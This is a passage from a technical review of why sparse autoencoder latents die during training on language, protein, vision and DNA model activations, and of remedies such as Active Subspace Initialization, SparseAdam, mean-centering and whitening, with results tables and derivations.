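Real activations vary at least slightly in almost every direction, so simply counting those directions says little. Effective rank measures how evenly the data vary across them. Researchers first subtract the average activation vector. They then use singular value decomposition, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much the data vary along each one. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is proportional to the standard deviation along direction $k$. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy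 of the singular values' shares:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

If the data vary equally in three directions, each share is 1/3 and the effective rank is 3. If the singular values are instead 8, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.64, and the effective rank is 1.9.

Simon and colleagues calculate the shares from variances (the squares of the standard deviations), which gives the largest directions more weight. The second example has an effective rank of 1.2 by their definition, so figures from the two studies are not comparable.

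Wang and colleagues collected 10 million activation vectors from each site they studied. Halfway through Llama 3.1 8B, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 2,520, or 62% of the 4,096 dimensions. Five separate samples gave almost the same value. MLP outputs and the residual stream had effective ranks of around 90% of the dimensions.

They also tested how many directions the language model needs, by keeping only those with the largest singular values. For attention outputs, 39% of the directions were enough to recover over 99% of the loss. MLP outputs needed 95% and the residual stream 97%.

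Attention outputs had a lower effective rank than MLP outputs in every model family tested, but the residual stream's effective rank was less consistent. In Qwen3-4B, it was 990, below the attention outputs' 1,122. In Qwen3-8B, it was 3,140 on varied Chinese text but 2,000 on computer code. A narrow corpus may therefore make activations vary in fewer directions, which could be a problem for SAEs trained on a single field.

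Much of the low rank comes from the output projection, which shrinks some directions far more than others. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads write to overlapping parts of the space. The 32 heads could fill all 4,096 dimensions only if their 128-dimensional outputs did not overlap.

### Low effective rank and dead latents

Wang and colleagues compared effective rank with the number of dead latents across the *Llama Scope* SAEs with about 32,000 latents. The sites with low effective rank had the most dead latents. These sites were the attention outputs at every layer and the MLP outputs at the last two layers.

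They then trained their own TopK SAEs at three layers, varying the width and $k$. The table shows the share of dead latents under the 10-million-token rule, for dictionaries of 32,768:

| Site | Effective rank | $k = 32$ | $k = 64$ | $k = 128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
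| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Attention outputs had many more dead latents at every layer, but effective rank does not explain all the differences. With $k = 32$, 46% of latents died on the residual stream at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23, although the effective ranks were almost equal. With $k = 128$, more latents died on the attention outputs of layer 23 than on those of layer 15, although layer 15 has the lower effective rank.

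Wider dictionaries had a larger share of dead latents on attention outputs, but also more live ones. At layer 15 with $k = 64$, increasing the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 latents raised the share of dead latents from 42% to 67% and the number of live ones from about 9,600 to about 21,300.

### Why a random direction is a poor start

Suppose nearly all the variation in the data lies within 768 of the 4,096 dimensions. A latent pointing in a random direction has, on average, 768/4,096, or 19%, of its squared length in those active dimensions. The rest lies where the data hardly vary, so it adds almost nothing to the latent's response. A latent of the same length that lay entirely within the active dimensions would respond about $\sqrt{4096/768} \approx 2.3$ times as strongly.

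At the start of training, nearly all latents have this disadvantage. The ones that fire get gradients and can turn towards the active part, which increases their values. The others do not move, so they become less likely to reach the top $k$.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Wang and colleagues found a strong correlation between low rank and dead latents, but they say the causal mechanism is unresolved and could involve the optimizer or competition between latents. Their SAEs also started with all biases at zero, so a large average activation may have caused some of the dead latents.

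The evidence of competition is clearer in more extreme cases, such as the genomic model Evo 1, where a few directions carry nearly all the variance. Simon and colleagues found that the latents best aligned with those directions consistently ranked in the top $k$, even before training. Some latents with moderately large variation also never fired, because they rose and fell with a stronger latent and so never outranked it.

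### Active Subspace Initialization

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Active Subspace Initialization (ASI), starts every latent in the part of the space where the data vary most:

1. Collect a batch of activation vectors and subtract their average.
2. Use singular value decomposition to find the directions of greatest variation.
3. Keep the top 768 of the 4,096 directions. These define the active subspace.
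4. Give every latent a random decoder direction.
5. Project each decoder direction onto the active subspace, which removes the part that lies outside it.
6. Set each encoder direction equal to the matching decoder direction, as in tied initialization.

For example, if three-dimensional data vary only along the first two axes, a latent that would have started at (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) starts at (0.48, 0.36, 0). In matrix form, if the columns of $V$ are the 768 directions and each row of $W$ is a decoder direction, step 5 replaces $W$ with $WVV^\top$. Training then proceeds as usual, and latents can leave the subspace.

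The table compares ASI with AuxK and with no remedy, on the attention outputs of layer 15. Each dictionary has 32,768 latents, and the figures are averages over three seeds:

| $k$ | Dead, no remedy | Dead, AuxK | Dead, ASI | Error, no remedy | Error, AuxK | Error, ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20,395 | 37 | 11 | 0.363 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 50 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
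| 60 | 12,239 | 76 | 3 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.300 |
| 70 | 8,855 | 115 | 2 | 0.293 | 0.291 | 0.286 |

Both methods kept almost every latent alive, and ASI gave the lowest error each time. Using anywhere from 256 to 2,048 directions worked acceptably. Projecting the latents onto a random subspace made every measure worse, so the benefit comes from choosing directions in which the data vary.

Wang and colleagues tested whether ASI fills the dictionary with latents that fire but mean nothing. They rated 50 latents from an ASI dictionary and 50 from an ordinary TopK one on a five-point scale, without knowing which was which. The ASI latents averaged 3.54 and the TopK latents 3.52. ASI therefore seems to produce more latents of about the same quality, though the sample was small.

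Starting within the active subspace did not make the SAE worse at reconstructing the rest of the space either. Both dictionaries had nearly equal reconstruction errors outside the subspace, and almost none of their live latents pointed strongly outside it. The signal there may be too weak for an SAE to learn, or it may contain no separate features.

ASI made little difference on the residual stream at layer 15, which already varies in most directions. It also helped little when many latents were active early in training. A method Anthropic describes on the Transformer Circuits Thread sets the encoder biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each activation vector at the start. Anthropic considers this important for avoiding dead latents. ASI barely improved JumpReLU SAEs trained this way, and it failed with TopK SAEs that start with a high $k$ and gradually lower it, as the *Llama Scope*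 SAEs do.

Wang and colleagues found that latents tend to drift out of the active subspace while many are firing. For these methods, they recommend reducing the activations to the active subspace until L0 reaches its target, then continuing training in the full space.

Simon and colleagues found another limit in layers where one or two directions carry nearly all the variance, because those directions still dominate a subspace of 768 directions. On Evo 1, ASI kept most latents from dying only when it used one or two directions, so the whole dictionary started on a line or a plane. Simon and colleagues recommend whitening for such layers.

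### Stale momentum and SparseAdam

A latent with a good starting direction can still die during training, and the optimizer may be responsible. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and another, $v$, of its square. With the usual settings, these are

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad v_t = 0.999\,v_{t-1} + 0.001\,g_t^2,$$

and each step changes the weight by the learning rate times $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$.

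If a weight gets the same gradient $g$ at every step, $m$ settles at $g$ and $v$ at $g^2$, so the weight moves by one learning rate per step. If its latent then stops firing, $m$ takes a while to fade, so the weight keeps moving in an outdated direction. $v$ also shrinks slowly, and is almost zero after 10,000 steps without firing.

When the latent next fires, again with gradient $g$, $m$ is about $0.1g$ and $\sqrt{v}$ is about $0.032g$. The weight immediately moves by about 3 times the learning rate, and by about 31 times the learning rate in total as $m$ fades over the following steps, even if the latent does not fire during those steps. A change this large can stop the latent from ever firing again.

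Bricken, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner*, named this problem stale momentum. The paper predates Anthropic's one-layer study and has the same first author. The team studied image classifiers in which only the $k$ most active neurons fire. When they trained these directly on images with Adam, neurons kept dying. Plain gradient descent keeps no running averages and so avoids stale momentum, but neurons could still die if the learning rate was too low. The largest updates came when a neuron fired after a long inactive period, and the team thought these did more damage than the outdated updates made while it was inactive.

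PyTorch's *SparseAdam* optimizer skips every weight whose gradient is zero. If the gradient is (0, 5, 0, 0, 9), it updates only the second and fifth weights and their running averages. In the example above, both averages would stay the same while the gradient is zero, and the next update would be the learning rate instead of three times the learning rate.

Bricken and colleagues doubted that this would be enough, because the averages would still be out of date when the neuron fired again. In the example, nine-tenths of the first new update comes from old gradients, but the update is a normal size, which may matter most.

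Lieberum and colleagues trained the Gemma Scope SAEs with Adam set to use only the current gradient in place of $m$. A silent latent then does not change, but large updates are still a problem. In the same example, the weight would move by about 31 times the learning rate in a single step.

Developers of an open SAE training library report that two other optimizers, Muon and Signum, also fixed their problems with dead latents and roughly halved training time. When one developer used Muon to train a stack of several sparse layers, the number of dead latents still grew with each added layer, but a lower learning rate reduced the share of dead latents to about 3%. These informal reports are weaker evidence than controlled comparisons.

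Changing the SAE can also reduce dead latents without a new optimizer or an extra loss. Brzozowski and Chung had tested aligned training on ReLU SAEs, and found that it also reduced dead latents in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with about 65,000 latents.

### Are revived latents useful?

Wang and colleagues also trained dictionaries with up to a million latents on the attention outputs of layer 15. At the largest size, 87% of the latents in an ordinary TopK SAE were dead. ASI alone reduced this share but still left many dead latents, more than AuxK did. Using ASI and SparseAdam together brought the share below 1% and gave the lowest reconstruction error. This result does not show how well SparseAdam would work without ASI.

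At this size, the AuxK dictionary had more live latents than the one trained with ASI alone, but its reconstructions were worse. For a given number of live latents, AuxK also had the highest error of the methods compared. Wang and colleagues conclude that the latents AuxK revives contribute little to reconstruction.

The smaller dictionaries suggest that this depends on $k$. With $k = 40$, the AuxK dictionary had about 20,000 more live latents than the one with no remedy, and its error was 5.5% lower. With $k = 70$, it had about 8,700 more, over a quarter of the dictionary, but its error was only 0.8% lower. ASI lowered the error by 7.2% with $k = 40$ and 2.5% with $k = 70$, with almost the same number of live latents as AuxK.

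The attention outputs of layer 7 show the difference most clearly. AuxK left 98 of 32,768 latents dead and ASI left 5,308, but reconstruction error was about 3% lower with ASI. Choosing the dictionary with fewer dead latents would therefore mean choosing the one with worse reconstructions.

One possible reason is that AuxK trains dead latents on what the live ones fail to reconstruct, which may be partly noise. Wang and colleagues did not test this. They also left AuxK out of their blind ratings, so it is unclear whether the latents it revives are as easy to interpret as the others.

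## AlphaFold 3 and ESM3: latents that are dead before training begins

On Llama's attention outputs, latents tend to die when they start in directions where the data hardly vary. Latents can also die because the average activation is far from zero. Most of a dictionary can then be dead before training starts, however varied the data are.

Simon and colleagues trained identical TopK SAEs on models of text, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. By default, the SAEs had 8,192 latents, kept 64 per token and were trained on about 410 million tokens.

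For every language model, the team found settings that left no latents dead. For many protein and vision models, most latents died even with the best settings. The type of data doesn't fully explain this difference, because the share of dead latents also varied within ESM3, a language model of proteins. It ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones, with the same SAE each time, so the cause had to be something about the activations that changes between layers.

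### A constant shift and a varying signal

In the layers with many dead latents, a few dimensions of the activation vector are large on every token and vary little between tokens. Simon and colleagues call these outlier dimensions. The *Qwen-Scope* team removed extreme activation vectors, which occur on only a few tokens, but removing a few tokens does not help with outlier dimensions because they are present on every token.

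An SAE's biases usually start at zero, so the pre-activation of latent $i$ is at first just $w_i \cdot x$, where $w_i$ is its encoder direction. If $\mu$ is the average activation vector, this splits into two parts:

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}.$$

The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal depends on what the input contains.

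Suppose an activation vector has 1,000 dimensions. One of them is always close to 1,000, and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.01 on the outlier dimension shifts a latent's pre-activation by 10. The encoder direction has length one, so the other dimensions add variation with a standard deviation of only about 1, and the latent fires on every input. With a weight of −0.01, the shift is −10 and the latent never fires. Both weights are small, since a random direction in 1,000 dimensions typically has weights of about 0.03. Only the few latents with almost no weight on the outlier dimension respond to the content of the input.

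Simon and colleagues measure outlier severity as

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. If the average activation is (30, 40) and the standard deviations are (3, 4), then $\gamma$ is 50/5 = 10. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, it is about 32.

### Deriving the death rates

The share of latents that are dead at the start follows from $\gamma$ and the randomness of the directions $w_i$. If $w_i$ is a random direction in $d$ dimensions, its dot product with any fixed vector is roughly normally distributed. The shifts therefore vary from latent to latent with a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, and the signals vary from input to input with a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$.

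A latent with a negative shift is still alive if its signal is large enough on at least one input. Among 100,000 normally distributed values, about one is more than 4.26 standard deviations above the average. A latent is therefore stuck below zero if its shift is lower than $-4.26\,\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the shifts turns this limit into $-4.26/\gamma$, and $d$ cancels out. The share of latents below the limit is

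$$P(\text{stuck below zero}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = 4.26,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations from its average.

In a TopK SAE, a latent must also rank among the $k$ largest. When $\gamma$ is high, the shifts differ much more than the signals do, so nearly the same latents win on every input. With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, the winners are the top 0.8%, whose shifts are more than $t = 2.42$ standard deviations above the average. Any other latent fires only if its signal can close the gap, which gives

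$$P(\text{never in the top } k) = \Phi\left(t - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right).$$

This share includes the latents that always stay below zero. The formula assumes that the threshold for entering the top $k$ is the same for every input, which is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3.

| $\gamma$ | Stuck below zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
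| 1 | almost 0% | – |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| no upper limit | 50% | 99.2% |

The share stuck below zero cannot pass 50%, because only half of all random directions point partly away from the average. In the last row, the 64 latents that point most directly towards the average fire on every input, and the other 8,128 never fire.

AlphaFold 3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15. By these formulas, 39% of its latents should start out below zero on every input, and another 59% should be positive on some inputs but always outranked. The measured total of dead latents before training was 99%.

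Testing on more inputs hardly changes these figures. At $\gamma = 15$, increasing the number of inputs from 10,000 to a million lowers the predicted share of latents stuck below zero only from 40% to 38%. These latents therefore differ from the rare but useful ones that a short test can wrongly count as dead.

A wider dictionary does not help much either. At $\gamma = 5$, the formula gives about 480 live latents out of 8,192 at the start. With 131,072 latents and the same $k$, it gives about 950, so a dictionary 16 times as wide starts with only about twice as many live latents.

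### The test on 454 layers

On artificial data, the number of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$. The curves were the same whether Simon and colleagues changed the size of the data's average or its spread, so the number of dead latents seems to depend on the ratio of the two.

They then compared $\gamma$ with the initial death rate across 454 layers of 19 models. They fitted nothing to the data, and the rank correlation was 0.82 for latents stuck below zero and 0.89 for latents that never reach the top $k$. This means layers with a higher $\gamma$ tend to have more dead latents, but a rank correlation can't show whether the predicted percentages are right.

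Most layers were also close to the predicted curve for latents stuck below zero, but some layers of ESM3 and a smaller protein model, ESM2-650M, had 5–15% fewer such latents than predicted. The formula assumes that signals are normally distributed, but extreme values are more common in these layers. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest of 100,000 signals was typically 8 standard deviations above the average, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. The formula predicts that a latent with a shift of −6 standard deviations is dead, but in that layer a few inputs make it fire.

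The formula errs the opposite way on models such as Evo 1, where latents also die because the activations vary in very few directions.

Measured $\gamma$ can be too low if some tokens have much longer activation vectors than others, because these inflate $\sigma$. But a vector's length does not affect which latents fire, since doubling it doubles every latent's pre-activation and leaves their order unchanged. The researchers therefore normalised each vector before measuring $\gamma$, though not before training the SAEs. In DINOv3-7B, a vision model, normalising raised $\gamma$ about fivefold in the typical layer. Without normalisation, the layers with a higher $\gamma$ appeared to have fewer dead latents.

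### How dead latents recover

To see how dead latents revive during training, Simon and colleagues mainly used artificial data, where they could choose $\gamma$ and freeze parts of the SAE.

With $\gamma = 20$, the latents that were positive but ranked below the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 training steps. At the start, only latents that point towards the average activation fire, and they first learn to reconstruct it. Their decoder directions have length one, so reconstructing a large average takes large latent values. Later these values fall, and so does the threshold for entering the top $k$, which lets the lower-ranked latents fire.

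The same fall pushes some live latents below zero. With $\gamma = 14$, the share of outranked latents dropped by 52 percentage points during this period, while the share stuck below zero rose by 15. With $\gamma = 30$, the first share dropped by 32 points and the second rose by 31, so the total share of dead latents hardly changed even though many latents had died or revived. The team saw the same pattern in AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

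Whether latents stay stuck below zero depends on the shared bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, which the SAE subtracts from every input. If this bias reached the average activation, the shift would disappear. With $\gamma = 20$, the number of stuck latents fell slowly as training updated the bias, and had not quite reached zero after 2 million steps. With the bias frozen, no latent that started below zero revived.

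The bias learns slowly because Adam typically changes each of its values by no more than about the learning rate per step. If an outlier dimension has an average of 1,000 and the learning rate is 0.0001, the bias needs about 10 million steps to reach it, even if every step is in the right direction. A single step that changes an encoder weight by 0.0001 changes the pre-activation by 0.1, because the weight is multiplied by 1,000. Live latents therefore learn to reconstruct the average long before the bias does.

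Once the weights have reduced the error, little remains to push the bias further. With $\gamma = 20$, the bias covered about 87% of the distance in a million steps of normal training. When the team froze every weight and trained only the bias, it covered 99% in about 120,000 steps.

### Why AuxK does not speed this up

AuxK applies ReLU to the dead latents' pre-activations, so a latent with a negative pre-activation adds nothing to the extra reconstruction and gets no gradient from it. Simon and colleagues also found that the bias was learned at the same speed with and without AuxK at every $\gamma$ they tried.

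AuxK still reduced the number of latents stuck below zero in some cases. It gives outranked latents a gradient, which keeps them from sliding below zero while the threshold for entering the top $k$ falls. When $\gamma$ is between about 10 and 20, many of the latents that get stuck without AuxK slide below zero during training, so AuxK makes a large difference. When $\gamma$ is 30 or above, most of them are below zero from the start, and AuxK has little effect.

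The exponential in ghost gradients should give a gradient to latents with negative pre-activations, but its slope at a pre-activation of −10 is only about 0.00005. The team suspects this is why ghost gradients did not fix the problem either.

### Why more data is a poor cure

On artificial data with $\gamma$ of 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of the average within 200,000 steps, or about 800 million examples at a batch size of 4,096. With $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50–70% of the distance to the average after 2 million steps, or about 8 billion examples, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead.

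Those runs drew on only a million distinct samples, so the figures measure how much training the bias needs, not how much new data. Simon and colleagues could estimate the centre of a model's activations well enough from 500 tokens, so the SAE already has enough information about the average. Billions more tokens would help only because each batch moves the bias another small step.

AlphaFold 3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of latents were dead at the start of training on each. But the average activation has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold 3 and about 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold 3, compared with 83% on ESM3. The ratio $\gamma$ therefore predicts how many latents start out dead, but recovery time also depends on the length of the average activation. The team reports 72% dead latents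 for AlphaFold 3 in its main comparison, well below the 98% here, so the final figure must also depend on the training settings.

SAEs trained on language models can also start with many dead latents. Before training, 33% were dead in the worst layer of GPT-2 and 68% in the worst layer of ModernBERT. Dead latents recover much faster when $\gamma$ is low, which helps explain why these SAEs often end up with few of them even though nobody corrected for the average.

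### Starting the bias at the centre

Mean-centering removes the shift by setting $b_{\text{dec}}$ to the centre of the activations before training. It adds no computation during training, because the SAE already subtracts this bias. Without AuxK, it reduced the share of latents that were dead at initialization from 83% to almost zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold 3.

The difference lasted through training. On layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end in the ordinary SAE and about 25% with AuxK, while the share in the mean-centered SAE stayed close to zero.

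To check whether the extra live latents were useful, Simon and colleagues took 187 biological concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of annotated proteins. They counted how many had at least one latent that detected them with an F1 score above 0.7:

| Latents | Concepts found, no centering | Concepts found, mean-centered |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

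A mean-centered dictionary of 2,048 latents found more concepts than an uncentered one four times as wide. Without centering, quadrupling the width added only 12 concepts, probably because most of the added latents were dead.

The number of live latents may not explain the whole gap. If 75% of the latents in the uncentered dictionary of 8,192 were dead, as in the team's other runs on this layer, about 2,000 were live. The mean-centered dictionary of 2,048 could not have had many more, yet it covered 27 more concepts. This comparison is rough because the 75% figure comes from runs with $k = 64$, while these dictionaries used $k = 16$. The team also chose the 187 concepts from a list of 833 because an earlier protein model had represented them at least moderately well, so the counts do not measure what share of biological concepts either dictionary covers.

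Rescaling every activation vector to a standard length, a common preprocessing step, also lowered the share of dead latents on ESM3, to about 20%. But the resulting dictionary found fewer concepts than the uncentered one. AuxK similarly reduced dead latents on Llama's attention outputs without producing a better dictionary.

Mean-centering also worked in other types of SAE, with some exceptions. In a JumpReLU SAE for the vision model DINOv2-L, it reduced the share of dead latents from 63% to zero. On AlphaFold 3 and Evo 1, mean-centered JumpReLU SAEs also had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents fired at a time instead of the intended 64. The absence of dead latents is misleading here because these SAEs are no longer sparse in the intended sense.

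### Choosing the centre

The ordinary average can be a bad estimate of the centre if a few tokens have extremely long activation vectors. The average of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 96 is 20, which is far from every number in the list. Simon and colleagues therefore use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors, which a few extreme values barely affect. The choice made little difference for 15 of the 19 models. The table shows the share of dead latents at initialization for the other four, each at the layer where it mattered most:

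| Model | No centering | Average | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four, subtracting the ordinary average killed more latents than doing nothing.

Earlier SAE developers differed on centering. Bricken and colleagues started the bias at the center of the data in 2023, and Gao and colleagues also centered their data, saying only that it helped training. In its April 2024 method, Anthropic started all biases at zero and still had fewer than 1% dead latents, which is plausible if $\gamma$ was low in the language models it used.

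Anthropic's January 2025 method sets the encoder biases from a data sample. This also corrects for the average, because a latent with a large negative shift gets a large positive bias. Anthropic also added a small penalty on latents that do not fire. Unlike AuxK, this penalty gives a gradient to latents stuck below zero, and Anthropic found it extremely helpful for reducing dead latents. No controlled test supports either measure on a protein model with a high $\gamma$, where the problem is worst.

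### Latents that die after training starts

Even with mean-centering, a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can kill latents that start out alive. In Simon and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5, a mean-centered ReLU SAE started with no dead latents, but about 80% died under a very strong L1 penalty.

The formulas cover only the start of training, but a large average activation also seems to cause latents to die later in training. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, tested this with ReLU SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small. The unaltered activations had a $\gamma$ of 0.9, which Norton raised by shifting every activation vector in the direction of the average while keeping the overall size of the inputs the same.

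After training, 0.2% of latents were dead at the original $\gamma$, 23% at twice the original, 84% at four times and 99% at eight times. The largest $\gamma$ is about 7, so the formula predicts that only a little over a quarter of the latents would be stuck below zero at the start. Most of the others must have died during training, and at the two highest values of $\gamma$ most deaths came within the first 50 steps.

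This may happen because, when all activations lie far from zero in the same direction, a change to a latent's weights moves its pre-activation the same way on every token. One large update can then push the pre-activation below zero on all of them. Subtracting the mean also reduced these deaths. At a learning rate three times as high, 41% of latents died on the original activations and 0.5% on the mean-centered ones.

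Norton's method of raising $\gamma$ keeps the overall size of the activations fixed, so their varying part shrinks and the sparsity penalty becomes relatively stronger. When Norton adjusted the penalty to compensate, or removed it, the share of dead latents still rose overall as $\gamma$ increased, but not at every step. Without a penalty, many latents died even at the original $\gamma$, which Norton could not explain. The runs were short and used none of the usual remedies, such as resampling, so the percentages may be much lower in ordinary SAE training.

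### Evo 1 and whitening

Mean-centering was enough at the middle layer of every model that Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on, except Evo 1. In Evo 1, it reduced the share of dead latents at initialization from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Centering left no latents stuck below zero, but the remaining dead latents were all outranked by other latents, because 4 of the 4,096 directions in the activations accounted for 99% of the variance.

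PCA whitening gives every direction the same variance. It subtracts the average activation, finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variation as in the calculation of effective rank, and divides the activation along each one by its standard deviation:

$$x' = D^{-1/2} E^\top (x - \mu),$$

where the columns of $E$ are the directions and $D$ holds their variances. Suppose two-dimensional data have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. A latent pointing along the first axis has pre-activations ten times as large as one pointing along the second, so it nearly always wins. After whitening, both have a variance of 1 and compete equally.

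Rescaling each original dimension to a variance of 1 is not enough, because dimensions can rise and fall together. If two dimensions are always equal, each can have a variance of 1 while all the variation lies along the diagonal between them. On Evo 1, this rescaling only reduced the share of dead latents from 73% to 49%, while whitening reduced it to zero. With partial whitening, the number of dead latents fell steadily as the variances became more equal, reaching zero about 60% of the way to full whitening.

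Having no dead latents at initialization does not show that the whitened dictionary is useful. In Evo 1, whitening reduces the four dominant directions' share of the variance from 99% to 0.1% and raises the share of the other 4,092 from 1% to 99.9%. If those 4,092 directions contain mostly noise, the SAE will use most of its latents to represent noise. Reconstructing whitened activations also changes the training objective, because an error in a minor direction counts as much as an error in a major one.

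Whitening has had a more thorough test on language models, where the variance is less concentrated. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, compared SAEs with and without whitening on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They converted the reconstructions back to the original scale before computing the error, so major directions still counted for more. The table shows averages across their settings:

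| SAE type | Measure | Standard | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Explained variance | 81.3% | 77.2% |
| ReLU | Accuracy of detecting a concept with one latent | 75.7% | 81.2% |
| TopK | Explained variance | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| TopK | Accuracy of detecting a concept with one latent | 75.4% | 80.9% |

Whitening made single latents better at detecting concepts but made reconstruction worse. Two other tests remove latents to see whether they affect only the intended concept. On these tests, whitening greatly improved the results of ReLU SAEs but did not clearly change those of TopK SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction may be worse because latents represent noisy directions.

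Whitening therefore has a cost, and Simon and colleagues recommend it only where mean-centering leaves many latents dead. They expect this when the effective rank, measured from variances, is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. The table shows the eight models with a layer below that level, with the share of dead latents at initialization:

| Model and layer | Effective rank, share of dimensions | No preprocessing | Mean-centered | Whitened |
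|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1, layer 14 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | 0.12% | 74.6% | 23.5% | 0% |
| ESM2-3B, layer 1 | 1.22% | 98.1% | 25.7% | 0% |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | 1.30% | 55.8% | 2.3% | 0% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | 1.44% | 98.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| ProGen2-base, layer 1 | 1.44% | 59.5% | 22.6% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | 1.80% | 61.4% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ProGen2-large, layer 1 | 1.85% | 51.0% | 0.5% | 0% |

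The 2% threshold is a rough guide, since mean-centering was enough in three of the eight cases. Even where it left 20–25% of latents dead, the team expects most of them to revive during training, because they are merely outranked by other latents and can revive before the bias adjusts.

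## Synthetic data with known features: what more data does not fix

Mean-centering and similar remedies can keep nearly every latent alive, but a live latent may still fail to match any feature of the studied model. This is hard to check on a real model because its features are unknown. In a synthetic benchmark, the researcher chooses the features as a set of directions, decides how often each one is active, and generates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. The SAE is trained only on these sums, and the researcher can then compare its latents with the true directions. Generating samples takes little compute, so an SAE can be trained on hundreds of millions of them. If its latents still don't match the true directions, a shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason.

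### What unique recovery requires

Some limits apply to every method of dictionary learning. Suppose each activation vector is a sum of at most $k$ of $m$ feature directions. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out when such data determine the directions, apart from their order and scale. One condition is that no two different codes with at most $k$ active features produce the same activation vector. The small example at the start, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), meets this condition for $k = 1$ but not for $k = 2$, because the codes (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5) both give (3, 4).

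The samples must also be varied enough. If the features' strengths are random, $k + 1$ samples of every possible combination of $k$ features are enough, for a total of

$$(k+1)\binom{m}{k}.$$

With 100 features and two active at a time, there are 4,950 combinations, so 14,850 samples are enough. With 16,384 features and 34 active at a time, the formula gives more than $10^{106}$ samples.

These counts guarantee a unique answer, but far fewer samples may be enough. The conditions for identifying features in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) require only as many samples as features. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 features, about 11 of them active at a time. The SAEs learned all 50 correctly from 15 million samples, while the formula gives about 450 billion. This was an easy case because the features were perpendicular.

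Not every combination has to appear in the data either. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that a smaller set of combinations can be enough if, for each feature, the combinations that contain it have no other feature in common. If nine features are arranged in a three-by-three grid, for example, the six combinations formed by the rows and columns are enough, because each feature is the only one its row and column share. Here the theorem requires 169 suitably varied samples of each combination, or about 1,000 in total. It also allows for noise, which shifts the recovered directions in proportion to its size.

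Even when the answer is unique, an SAE may not find it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the usual encoder is almost linear and may be too simple to compute the right sparse code, even with the correct dictionary. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover the features fully, but only when they are so sparse that nearly every activation vector contains just one.

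### Features that always occur together

Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), always appear together, and vary independently in strength. A dictionary with those two directions reconstructs every activation vector perfectly, but so does one with the directions (1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 1), using the same number of latents. If the two strengths are always equal, a single latent along (0.71, 0.71) is enough, so the sparser description merges the features.

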